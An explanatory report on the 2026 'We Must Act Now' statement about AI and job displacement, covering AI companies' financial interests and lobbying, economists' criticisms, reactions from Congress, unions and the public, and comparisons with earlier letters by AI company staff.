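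Amodei accepts part of the argument, since he has suggested taxing AI companies to support displaced workers. He also thinks AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices that their data centres cause, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. That pledge was easier to make than one to support displaced workers, because a utility can calculate how much a data centre adds to its costs, while nobody can yet say which of a bank's dismissals were due to Claude and which to a weak economy.

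### Sarah Friar and the federal "backstop"

Taxpayers can also bear the companies' investment risk. In November 2025, eight months before she signed "We Must Act Now", Sarah Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI hoped to raise money for its data centres from banks, private equity and perhaps the government. She spoke of a federal "backstop" or guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper. Lenders were cautious partly because they did not know how long expensive AI chips would stay useful.

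When the government guarantees a company's loan for a data centre, the company keeps any profits, but taxpayers cover the lenders' losses if it defaults. The guarantee can save the company a lot of money even if it costs the government nothing at first. On a $10 billion loan, a guarantee that cuts the interest rate from 9 percent to 6 percent saves the company $300 million a year. If the company has a 20 percent chance of defaulting and lenders would recover half their money, the guarantee costs taxpayers $1 billion on average.

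Friar wrote on LinkedIn the same evening that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. She said the word had "muddied the point" that government and industry both had to help build the country's industrial capacity. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI.

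These replies ruled out the guarantee, but OpenAI had already asked for other help. Nine days before Friar spoke, it wrote to the White House proposing to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and electrical equipment. The credit could be worth up to $3.5 billion on a $10 billion data centre. It would give public money to the owners of capital, while most of OpenAI's later economic proposals would tax those owners or help workers. OpenAI would argue that the country gains from having the data centres at home.

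A government might also rescue a developer without having promised to. Fried reports that Anthropic has $637 billion of computing commitments, and that its contracts require minimum payments even for capacity it doesn't use. But its customers often pay by usage and can leave. According to AI Now Institute's *Promote an Economic Agenda That Decenters AI*, AI companies accounted for more than 80 percent of the US stock market's gains in 2025, and shares make up nearly 30 percent of American households' net worth. The collapse of a large developer could therefore hurt millions of people who have never used its products. A public wealth fund that owned AI shares would give the government another reason to protect their price, including by avoiding regulation that might lower it.

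### Selling replacements while asking for complements

The staff who signed "We Must Act Now" called for AI that complements humans, but many of them work for companies whose stated goal sounds more like replacing them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu, who sees the pursuit of AGI as a plan to displace people, wants "a redirection" of AI, according to Axios. His fellow signatory Mordecai Kurz told Guggenheim that companies can choose how to design AI and should design it to augment workers.

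A developer can charge more for AI that replaces a worker than for AI that helps one. A tool that makes a $60,000 employee 20 percent more productive is worth about $12,000 a year to the employer, while a system that does the whole job is worth up to $64,590, the salary plus payroll tax. But the developer can sell the helpful tool for far more jobs. Among ten such employees, it could earn up to $120,000 by helping all of them and up to $64,590 by replacing one. Once its system can replace two, it could earn up to $129,180, more than it could by helping all ten. Competition would lower all these prices, but as AI improves, replacing workers can still become more profitable than helping them, even if no one at the company changes their values.

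Anthropic has plenty of room to capture more of its customers' spending. Half of the Fortune 500 companies pay it at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that those customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. Many of them spend far more on wages than on software, so a developer that wants to keep growing will eventually seek some of the money that now goes to wages.

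Amodei replies that Anthropic works with customers to find new sources of revenue, so that they can do more with their existing staff instead of only cutting costs. He says the company also keeps looking for ways to let people take an active part in AI's work. But he admits that the technology itself may cause lasting job losses, whatever Anthropic does.

Anthropic's usage data raise doubts about how far its efforts reach. In a September 2025 report, the company found that 77 percent of the business use it sampled through its programming interface involved handing tasks over to Claude, compared with about half in its ordinary chat product. This shows that many business customers buy Claude to do tasks without people. It doesn't prove that Anthropic pushes them towards replacement, because customers who build Claude into their software naturally choose tasks that run without a person. The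 payroll study found that young workers did worse in occupations where handing over tasks was more common, though handing over a task isn't the same as eliminating a job.

In his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap", published four years before he organised the statement, Erik Brynjolfsson argued that technologists, executives and policymakers have excessive incentives to favour AI that imitates human workers over AI that extends what workers can do. American tax law creates one of these incentives. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent, and equipment and software at about 5 percent. A developer that builds AI to replace workers is partly responding to this subsidy, which Congress could reduce without deciding which AI products are good for workers. OpenAI's proposal to tax capital more would help reduce it, and is one of the few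 company proposals that clearly run against shareholders' interests.

### What the money asked for

Political spending is a useful check on public statements, because a company that cares about a policy will usually pay people to promote it. The amounts below come from lobbying disclosures, campaign finance filings and Anthropic's own announcement. They predate the busiest months of the 2026 midterm campaign, so the final totals are probably higher.

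| Donor or client | Recipient or purpose | Amount | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying, 2025 | About $3 million | Several, including data centres and national AI rules |
| Anthropic | Federal lobbying, 2025 | About $3 million | Several, including export controls and AI safety |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future, 2025 | $25 million | One light national standard instead of state AI laws |
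| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., 2025 | $25 million | Support for President Trump |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, February 2026 | $20 million | Transparency rules, export controls, protection of state laws |

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave it about as much as the Brockmans did. The super PAC argues that a patchwork of state laws would cost the country jobs and growth, and its economic policy is mostly to let AI companies build quickly. Public First Action, which Brad Carson helps lead, opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something stronger. Anthropic named job growth among its reasons for giving to Public First Action, but the specific policies it listed were about transparency, chips, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

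Neither group made wage insurance, a public wealth fund or higher taxes on capital a main cause. So the companies and their leaders paid for campaigns over who regulates AI, but promoted their proposals about who receives its income through essays and research grants. One exception is that Anthropic asked the White House for better economic statistics in March 2025. Not all exceptions would appear in lobbying reports, because companies must list the subjects they discuss but not their positions or how much they spend on each. Most of the detailed economic proposals also came after these donations, so the 2027 session of Congress will be a fairer test.

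Brockman donated and Friar signed "We Must Act Now" as individuals, so if her signature isn't treated as OpenAI's position, his donations shouldn't be either. But a $25 million donation can buy advertisements in dozens of elections, and it is stronger evidence of a donor's priorities than a signature on a text that names no policy. Guggenheim reports that Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told Politico that "we absolutely cannot let the AI money silence us".

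These sums are small for the companies. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so its donation to Public First Action equals less than three hours of sales. The $350 million it promised for economic research and fellowships equals about two days. Anthropic has pledged far more to study and ease the economic transition than it gave to this campaign group, though research funding does not directly change the law.

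### When the interests coincide

Public anger harms companies that need permission to build. Tangermann says the pressures on Anthropic's share sale include politicians who campaigned against data centres and will soon help control Congress. According to Guggenheim, Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, had already called for a freeze on data-centre construction in June. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an expression of wider economic worries about AI. If he is right, companies will not end it by paying higher electricity bills, and they have a selfish reason to help people who fear for their jobs.

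If a shortage of data centres cost Anthropic 10 percent of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate, it would lose about $6.7 billion, or 19 times the amount it has pledged for research and fellowships. Spending several times that pledge on displaced workers could therefore be a good investment for its shareholders, if the spending made new data centres easier to build.

Companies can also gain from clear rules. Guggenheim reports that large developers want definite guidelines because the government has been handling each new model case by case. Predictable taxes would also help them, since a developer can plan for a known tax more easily than for one imposed suddenly after a wave of layoffs. Developers also depend indirectly on consumers, because their business customers will buy less AI if households cannot afford what those businesses sell.

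Company and public interests overlap most on measures that calm the public without reducing sales, such as faster unemployment payments, better statistics and retraining. They overlap less on taxes on AI profits, and least on rules that would slow the replacement of workers. The companies also have cheaper ways to deal with public anger. In late 2025, an advocacy group linked to Leading the Future announced a $10 million campaign to advertise AI's benefits, less than a tenth of what Anthropic promised for fellowships alone. Legislators who want lasting contributions from the companies would do well to write them into law while the companies still need permission to build.

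## How did economists, politicians, unions and the public receive the statement?

Economists argued for days about "We Must Act Now", mostly over its call to steer AI towards complementing people. Politicians and unions said a lot about AI and jobs in 2026, but neither the White House nor any member of Congress or union appears to have replied to the statement.

### How the press described it

Journalists variously described the 88-word statement as a warning, an admission and a call for regulation. The political scientist Dave Karpf quotes the New York Times headline, "Nearly 200 Economists and Tech Leaders Warn of A.I. Threats", in *On the Strategic Function of Anodyne Statements*. In Fortune, Lichtenberg wrote that economists were admitting to "flying blind". SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) described a "regulatory push",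 although the organisers never used the word "regulation".

Most reports mentioned the company signatories without saying in what capacity they had signed. The Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg called them "researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google", although Sarah Friar is a finance chief. The Associated Press story in Newsday described them more accurately as "computer scientists and some executives at tech companies". *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'* (Wong, 2026), in the Los Angeles Times, named five "tech leaders" who had signed. Of these, only Jack Clark works for a frontier AI developer.

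Silicon Canals said near the top of its story that the companies themselves had not signed the statement. Readers of only the wire reports could easily have concluded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had asked for guardrails.

### Signing up to policies that nobody has written

Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion that he worried about lending his name to the statement because the organisers might later publish a second one with specific policies. He guessed that few people would check who had signed which text, so everyone who signed the first would seem to support policies they had never seen.

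This could well happen to a famous economist, but the same worry applies to every general statement, and anyone who treated it as decisive could never sign one. Signatories can also protect themselves by explaining publicly what they meant. Daron Acemoglu did so within days, in a post that made clear he had not endorsed OpenAI's plans. Smith would consider signing if the organisers added specific policies, so he objects mainly to being asked for support before they have done so.

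The Berkeley economist Brad DeLong shared this suspicion. He republished Smith's essay as *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (Smith, 2026), with his own comments. He wrote that people who begin by asking everyone to agree that something must happen usually have a definite plan that they do not yet think they can sell. He compared the statement to a "marketing funnel for one faction's agenda", but could not say which faction or what agenda.

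The organisers let Acemoglu, a prominent critic of the AI industry, revise their draft. This is evidence against a hidden plan, because people with a settled agenda would be less likely to allow it. DeLong himself was not sure he would have refused to sign, because the statement seemed "such a slender thing".

Mordecai Kurz saw the same gap and drew the opposite conclusion. He signed, but told Guggenheim that the text gave governments no principle to follow. Its closing words come close to a principle, that AI should complement humans and benefit society, but they give no guidance for cases where the two aims conflict. If an AI system reads scans more accurately than radiologists and hospitals then employ fewer of them, patients gain and radiologists lose. Kurz would have companies design the system to help the radiologist. Someone who cares more about patients might disagree with him and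 could still sign the statement.

A text that satisfied Kurz would have alienated Smith further. Hardly anyone objected when Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, signed the statement, which said that AI could displace workers on a large scale. In October 2026 he drew criticism for a more specific claim. He told Axios that if he ran the council today, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff members with present or future doctorates. Furman (2026) writes in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that the response was generally negative, including from friends and former colleagues. He blamed himself for picking a provocative example that ended the conversation he had hoped to start. He still thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 did in his time, and he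 worries about "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs".

### Can anyone steer AI?

Smith also thinks steering would fail even if everyone agreed on the aim, because inventors cannot foresee how businesses will use what they invent. He says economists are no better at predicting this, and that many later studies contradicted Acemoglu's finding that companies that buy robots hire fewer people. He therefore thinks a panel of experts would hand out "rewards and punishments essentially at random", and the uncertainty would discourage useful research.

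The argument holds only if experts do no better than chance, which is a stronger claim than saying they make mistakes. Suppose companies propose 100 AI tools, of which half would raise demand for workers and half would lower it, and a panel can fund 50. If the panel guesses, it will fund about 25 of each kind and achieve nothing. If it judges each tool correctly 60 percent of the time, it will fund about 30 that help workers and 20 that hurt them. That may be worth doing if the funding is cheap, but not if the panel also delays the tools it rejects.

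A government can also steer without judging individual tools, by reducing the tax advantage of software over employees or by rewarding employers who retrain their staff. The statement's word "incentives" would cover both measures. Smith's objection is strong against a committee that picks research projects but much weaker against these measures.

Smith also asks who would do the steering, and complains that *Power and Progress*, by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, never answers this. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who signed the statement, outlined an answer in separate remarks that Newsday carried. He wants "collective, democratic choices" because market forces alone might leave most citizens behind. Elected governments have a better claim to decide than a panel of economists, but they would still have to work out which tools will help nurses.

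In posts that Axios quotes, John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, was glad that no "self-appointed 'policy maker'" had steered the steam engine, and said that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His examples are less one-sided than he suggests, because policymakers shaped both technologies from early on, sometimes badly. In 1775 the British Parliament extended James Watt's patent on the steam engine to 1800, which let Watt and his partner block rival designs. American nuclear power began as a government project, and the most common type of reactor descends from a design for submarines. Cochrane's argument is stronger for later nuclear regulation, which is one reason reactors became so expensive to build in the United States.

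Acemoglu replies to critics like Cochrane that companies already chose a direction for AI when they decided to pursue AGI. On this view, steering AI would replace one group's choice with another's. This rebuts the view that AI develops naturally if governments leave it alone, but Acemoglu also has to show that governments would choose better.

### Should governments wait until they can see the effects?

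Andrew McAfee calls the statement's last sentence "upstream governance", by which he means building rules for a technology before anyone knows what it will do. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* he argues against it because the effects may be small, existing institutions may cope with them, and some of the new rules may do harm. He points out that software job postings are up and that American median income is still rising. He also wonders how many signatories of the 2023 open letter, which asked for a pause in the largest AI experiments, still think the pause would have been a good idea.

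McAfee rewrote the statement to show what he would have signed. He and Erik Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps firms understand how AI is changing them. They have the same commercial interest in the subject, so their disagreement is probably about ideas.

| Subject | "We Must Act Now" | McAfee's version | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's power in ten years | "may become radically more powerful" | "is likely to become radically more powerful" | A possibility becomes a forecast |
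| Size of the change | Possibly "larger than the Industrial Revolution" | "Like previous world-changing technologies" | AI is no longer unprecedented |
| Speed | Possibly "a vastly shorter time frame" | Benefits and shocks "might come quickly" | No comparison with the past |
| Gains | "could bring" higher living standards, after the risks | "will bring" them, before the risks | Gains become certain and come first |
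| Harms | "could bring" risks, including "large-scale job displacement" | "will also bring new risks, harms, and disruptions" | Harms become certain, but jobs disappear from the text |
| Research | Act now to understand the economics | The same | Nothing |
| Action | "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI | "capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" | Governments deal with effects and leave the technology's direction alone |
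| Aim | AI that "complements humans and benefits society" | None | No test of success |

McAfee says he copied the first paragraph outright, but he changed its verb. His version has 82 words, six fewer than the original. He makes stronger claims about AI's power and the existence of harm, but someone who read only his version would not learn that economists were worried about jobs.

The most important change is the phrase "Like previous world-changing technologies". If AI resembles electricity, people will have decades to see its effects and respond, but Anton Korinek says in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement that AI may allow only a few years. The difference matters if, for example, a state needs three years to replace the computers that pay its unemployment benefits. If AI displaces workers steadily over ten years, the state can start at the first signs of trouble and have the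 new computers running before most of those workers lose their jobs, but if the displacement takes two years, the computers will arrive a year after it has ended.

McAfee can accept this example because he also wants people to build capabilities now, and a working benefits system is one of them. The two texts support many of the same measures, but they differ on rules and incentives meant to change what developers build. McAfee has the better case on that point for now, since nobody has much evidence about which designs help workers.

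McAfee's confidence in a quick response is less convincing. One reader commented that he assumes institutions can catch a system that moves faster than they can legislate, and that this "may be the weaker assumption". Another pointed out that Congress has done nothing about social media's harm to children in more than a decade.

McAfee is also annoyed that the organisers put job losses before the gains, because AI already has a bad reputation. He cites the economist Alan Blinder, who admitted that economists had lost the public argument over free trade, and McAfee fears they will lose the argument over technology too. But economists may have lost the trade argument partly because they talked about the gains to the country and too little about the workers whose factories closed. Mentioning displaced workers early could make the rest of the case more believable.

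Cochrane's main complaint is that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", which he thinks is absurd. The signatories would agree that they know little, which is why they ask first for a better understanding of the economics. But they ask for understanding and institutions in the same sentence, both "now", without saying that one should wait for the other. Cochrane could fairly reply that legislators who start on both today will write the rules before the research is done. The organisers could have met much of his objection by asking for better data this year and for rules only where the data supported them.

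DeLong would keep thought, rough consensus and action completely separate, in that order. He calls the phrase "must act now to understand" self-contradictory, but it isn't, because governments have to act to find things out. A new survey of employers, for example, needs money, staff and sometimes a law.

DeLong says economists should try to understand what determines whether a technology hurts workers. The factors he gives are how far it lowers prices, how much more customers then buy, how much labour each unit still needs, and whether existing workers lose their jobs or fewer newcomers enter the occupation. If AI cuts the labour in each unit of a product by 80 percent, customers must buy five times as much of it to keep the same number of people employed. In the Industrial Revolution, machines made the same cloth as hand weavers, and both the price of cloth and the weavers' incomes collapsed.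 DeLong fears this will happen again, but faster. He expects such changes to take about 30 years, but accepts that they might take only ten with AI.

Some critics thought that politicians would ignore the statement's caution. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, a newsletter essay from the day of the launch, predicts that they will miss the words "may" and "understand" and hear only urgency. SiliconANGLE's headline that day, about a "new regulatory approach", supports the prediction. As a warning, the essay cites the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which it blames for concentrating markets. That law may show that privacy rules can favour large companies, but it is a poor example of rushed legislation, because the European Commission proposed it in 2012 and the Union adopted it in 2016.

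The same essay notes that in March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on data centres, and that Representative Greg Casar wanted a tax on tokens. Politicians were evidently eager to act before any economist urged them to. The statement may have added little to the pressure for action, and it did not help them choose between good and bad measures.

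The analyst Larry Dignan objected to the words "could" and "may", but the signatories don't know what will happen, so it is honest of them to hedge. In Constellation Research's *The "We Must Act Now" AI Job Displacement Letter Is Mostly Alarm-Ringing* (2026), he also argues that it is too early for guardrails and that companies have blamed AI for layoffs that really corrected over-hiring after the pandemic. He may be right about the layoffs, but they are evidence about the past few years, and the signatories were writing about the next ten.

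By October, critics had turned to the chief executives. Experts told the Washington Examiner that jobs had held up far better than forecast, even in industries that seemed sensitive to AI (Hallas, 2026, *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions*). This is a problem for executives who gave dates and percentages, which the signatories of "We Must Act Now" had not done.

### A request for research money?

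Karpf is mainly interested in what the statement achieves, rather than whether it is true. He argues that AI companies owe much of their value to a general sense that they are building the future, which fades unless someone keeps renewing it. If a couple of months pass without public talk of radical change, he writes, the industry produces another manifesto or open letter. In his view, the text can be empty because the press reports the title and the Nobel laureates. He thinks the economists were really asking for research funding, and imagines political scientists signing a letter saying that elections might become more polarised, so governments should fund political science.

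Karpf is right that the statement was good publicity for the idea that AI will transform the economy. But he does not show that any AI company asked for it, and it did not come during a lull. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6, which Platformer praised in the same issue as its article on the statement. Acemoglu is also an unlikely participant in such a campaign, since he used the occasion to attack the industry's main goal. The closest link to a company is Korinek, an Anthropic employee who helped organise the statement, but he had been making the same argument before Anthropic hired him.

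Karpf's summary also omits the most disputed part of the statement, its closing call to steer AI. He writes that the signatories want people to do "a lot of thinking", which covers only the call to understand AI. McAfee refused to sign because he thought the ending expressed a clear philosophy of government. McAfee, Cochrane and Smith all objected to what the statement says, so Karpf is wrong to call it "substance-free".

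The charge about research money is stronger. Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that better data was among his highest priorities, and his laboratory would be among the first to use it. Lichtenberg, more kindly than Karpf, described the statement as a demand for "the infrastructure to see clearly". Economists do have an interest in getting this data, but some uses of it would not suit the people who demanded it. Public data would be equally available to the Yale Budget Lab, which keeps finding that AI has little effect on jobs, and to Smith, who could use it to argue that governments should do nothing.

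Brynjolfsson also argues that economists and policymakers still take the possible disruption too lightly. "I'm kind of worried that we're not going to be ready", he told the Times, and he called what was coming a tsunami. Better data would help show whether he is right, which makes it the easiest of the statement's aims to defend against all its critics, including those who think AI will do workers more good than harm.

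### The White House and Congress

In May, two months before the launch, Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, told CNBC that there was "no sign in the data" that AI was taking jobs, according to Briefs' *The White House Says AI Isn't Killing Jobs* (2026). He added that a "big taskforce" was studying what AI might mean for workers later. His view was compatible with the statement's first three sentences. Peter McCrory of Anthropic signed the statement even though he saw no visible effect on unemployment.

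President Trump's reasons for resisting alarm seem to be largely economic. In September, insiders told the New York Times that he feared any pause in AI-driven growth could bring down the wider economy, according to Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026). In public he called concerns about AI safety a "HOAX". His objection does not apply directly to the signatories of "We Must Act Now", who had not asked for a pause, but guardrails that slowed AI investment would worry him for the same reason. Raw Story adds that no single official coordinates AI policy. This may help explain the White House's silence, since nobody there was responsible for responding to the 16 Nobel laureates.

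House Democrats discussed AI the day after the launch, in a closed session on jobs, energy and child safety. Guggenheim does not describe the session as a response to the statement, and the leadership had presumably planned it earlier. Guggenheim's newsletter appears on the official website of Representative Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the commission that hosted the session. But the newsletter also mentions Lieu, so we can infer little from this about his view of the economists.

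Several members of Congress had already asked for some of the same things. In March, Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, were promoting a bill to create a commission on the economy of the future, which would develop laws to help workers through the change. Warner's office (2026) published Microsoft's endorsement of the bill. Warner had also joined Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, in asking the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to collect more data on AI and work. *Kelly, Warner, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Letter Pushing for Better Federal Data*, published by Kelly's office, gives nearly the same reason as Brynjolfsson, that lawmakers cannot respond well to changes they cannot measure. The senators' letter is easier to act on than the economists' statement because it names the agencies that should do the work.

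### Unions

American unions had issued their own call to "act now" by early May, two months before the economists did. More than 40 organisations wrote to Congress, including the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, and the unions of service, communications and food workers (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). They were more concerned with what employers already do with AI, such as discriminating against workers and invading their privacy, than with what AI may become in ten years. They wanted minimum federal protections that states could exceed.

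Unions had good reason to feel left out of "We Must Act Now", which calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders but not workers. The labour movement's preferred remedy is to give workers more power over how employers introduce AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, argues that workers need "countervailing power". In 2023, for example, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which studios cannot require writers to use AI.

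Bargaining of this kind partly answers Smith's question about who should steer. A union can negotiate once it knows what one employer plans to do with a general technology, without predicting how the technology will affect the whole economy, and it can renegotiate when the contract ends. But only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union, and union contracts don't cover people who never get a first job.

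Unions are divided over AI. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, called it the greatest threat to jobs in a very long time, and Trump disagreed, according to *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), an analysis in the Swedish working-life magazine Arbetsvärlden. But Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many unions see reasons to support the industry. One likely reason is that construction workers build the data centres. Some union leaders who embrace AI have met resistance from their own members, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026). A federation that represents both electricians and call-centre staff would have found it hard to endorse or reject the economists' statement without annoying some of its members.

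### Public opinion

Many Americans were uneasy about AI before the statement's launch. Two days earlier, hundreds of protesters marched to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with signs that read "Stop the AI race". Their demand went much further than anything the companies' employees signed that week.

Wong cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which roughly 40 percent of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31 percent expected equally good and bad effects. Fewer than three in ten were optimistic or unsure. Wong does not give the sample size or the exact question. Effects on society also include much more than jobs, so some of the pessimists may have been thinking of fake videos or lost privacy.

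The unions' letter to Congress cites polling, again without giving the sample or the question wording. It says that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favour keeping existing rules for AI security, and that 63 and 59 percent, respectively, want new regulations to protect society. The 88 and 79 percent figures match a 2025 Gallup survey, which asked whether the government should maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. People who said yes accepted slower AI development, which makes their answer more meaningful. But the question was not about unemployment, so their answers cannot show support for wage insurance or a tax on AI profits.

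None of these questions measures trust in AI companies either. A person who wants the government to act on jobs may still distrust OpenAI or Anthropic employees who ask for it. A pollster could test this by showing the statement to two random groups, telling only one that employees of AI companies had signed it, and comparing how many in each group agreed.

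## Have statements by AI company staff changed what companies or governments do?

A statement by AI company staff has an effect if a company or government does something it would not otherwise have done. Timing alone can't prove this, because legislators often pass bills they were drafting long before anyone published a statement. The evidence is better if officials cite the statement, or if a company reverses a decision days after its employees object. By this test, staff have had some influence on their employers and on a few legislators, but no government appears to have done anything about jobs because of "We Must Act Now".

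### Four statements compared

In June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to let staff speak openly about risks. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter about military uses of AI. "We Must Act Now" followed on 13 July and *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July.

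| Statement | Request | Addressed to | Company staff who signed | Employers' endorsement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | Freedom to raise concerns about risk without retaliation | AI companies | 13 current and former staff, six of them anonymous | None | Campaigners cited it in defence of state AI laws |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse military demands for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous killing | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Nearly 900, mostly below executive level | None, though Sam Altman said he wanted similar limits | OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract, then agreed to add limits on surveillance |
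| "We Must Act Now", 13 July 2026 | Study AI's economics and steer AI towards complementing people | Economists, policymakers and technology leaders | About 18 at launch, including a finance chief and two chief economists | None known | Public debate, but no known government action that cites it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research | US government | Over 1,200, including Dario Amodei and several chief scientists | OpenAI and Anthropic | A member of Congress supported it, but President Trump later rejected calls for regulation |

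### What the two earlier letters achieved

Most of the people who signed "A Right to Warn" had already left their companies. Of the five who still worked at one, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. "A Right to Warn" asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way of reporting concerns to boards and regulators, and to accept open criticism. It also asked for protection for staff who publish confidential information after other ways of raising concerns have failed.

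According to TIME, Google DeepMind did not comment, and OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that "rigorous debate is crucial". She did not accept any of the four requests, but OpenAI had partly met the first the month before, when it relaxed its non-disparagement terms. Campaigners later had to ask AI companies again to publish their whistleblowing policies.

"A Right to Warn" was more useful to people outside the companies. In December 2025, Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a coalition's letter opposing a federal override of state AI laws. The coalition cited the 2024 signatories as evidence that insiders expect retaliation, and credited insiders with helping to bring about state safeguards. California's SB 53, which gives whistleblowers limited protection, became law in September 2025, almost 16 months after "A Right to Warn". But the state's Senate had passed an earlier AI bill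 with whistleblower protections, SB 1047, two weeks before "A Right to Warn" was published. The signatories probably strengthened a campaign that legislators had already begun.

The February letter came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight, and the department began negotiating with Anthropic's rivals. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, the signatories thought the department was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in. They asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing these uses.

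Axios counted more than 160 signatories from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the first evening. The total was over 450 when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared and close to 900 by March, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI still signed its own contract with the Pentagon within days.

Current and former OpenAI employees criticised the company's Pentagon contract on social media, and more people than usual uninstalled ChatGPT that weekend, Palazzolo reported. On the Monday night, OpenAI announced changes that would bar the military from using its models for domestic surveillance through commercially obtained data. Altman also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services. He called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating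 with the Pentagon*). Axios reported a day later that the two sides had not formally signed the new language.

This is the best case for staff having changed what a frontier AI developer did. Within days, OpenAI changed the contract on a subject its employees had raised, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted a mistake. But customers were leaving at the same time, and Altman had already told employees that he wanted the same limits as Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. The reported changes covered surveillance but not autonomous weapons, the letter's other subject. Staff probably helped bring about the change, but nobody can say how much was due to the letter rather than the uninstalls.

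Employees also had leverage through resigning, because an AI company can easily ignore a letter but has to replace a senior engineer who leaves. Fortune reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the dispute.

Staff from rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, signing in a personal capacity. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked most of the government's measures against Anthropic. She wrote in her order that outside briefs had described harm to the public interest, including a chilling of open discussion about AI safety. She didn't say that the employees' brief was decisive. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate measure. Still, a brief has an advantage over an open letter because it goes to someone who has to rule on the question.

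### Why two companies endorsed "Pacing the Frontier"

According to Notebookcheck, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed it as companies soon after it was published. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that it had 1,134 signatories on its first day. A week later it had more than 1,300.

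Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for much the same thing in June. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation the following week that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Pachocki signed the staff statement in July.

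Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the petition its employees signed. OpenAI's endorsement is therefore poor evidence that employees persuaded the company of anything.

OpenAI's staff were much more willing to sign *Pacing the Frontier* than the February letter, which challenged their leaders. Roughly 60 of them were among the February letter's first 450 signatories, while 330 were on the first-day list for *Pacing the Frontier* in July. The number of Google signatories fell from almost 400 to 191 between the same two lists. The two texts also cover different topics, so the support of OpenAI's leaders may explain only part of the change.

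Endorsing the statement did not require either company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signatories "don't want a pause" but want to be able to arrange one later, with a third party to check that everyone complies.

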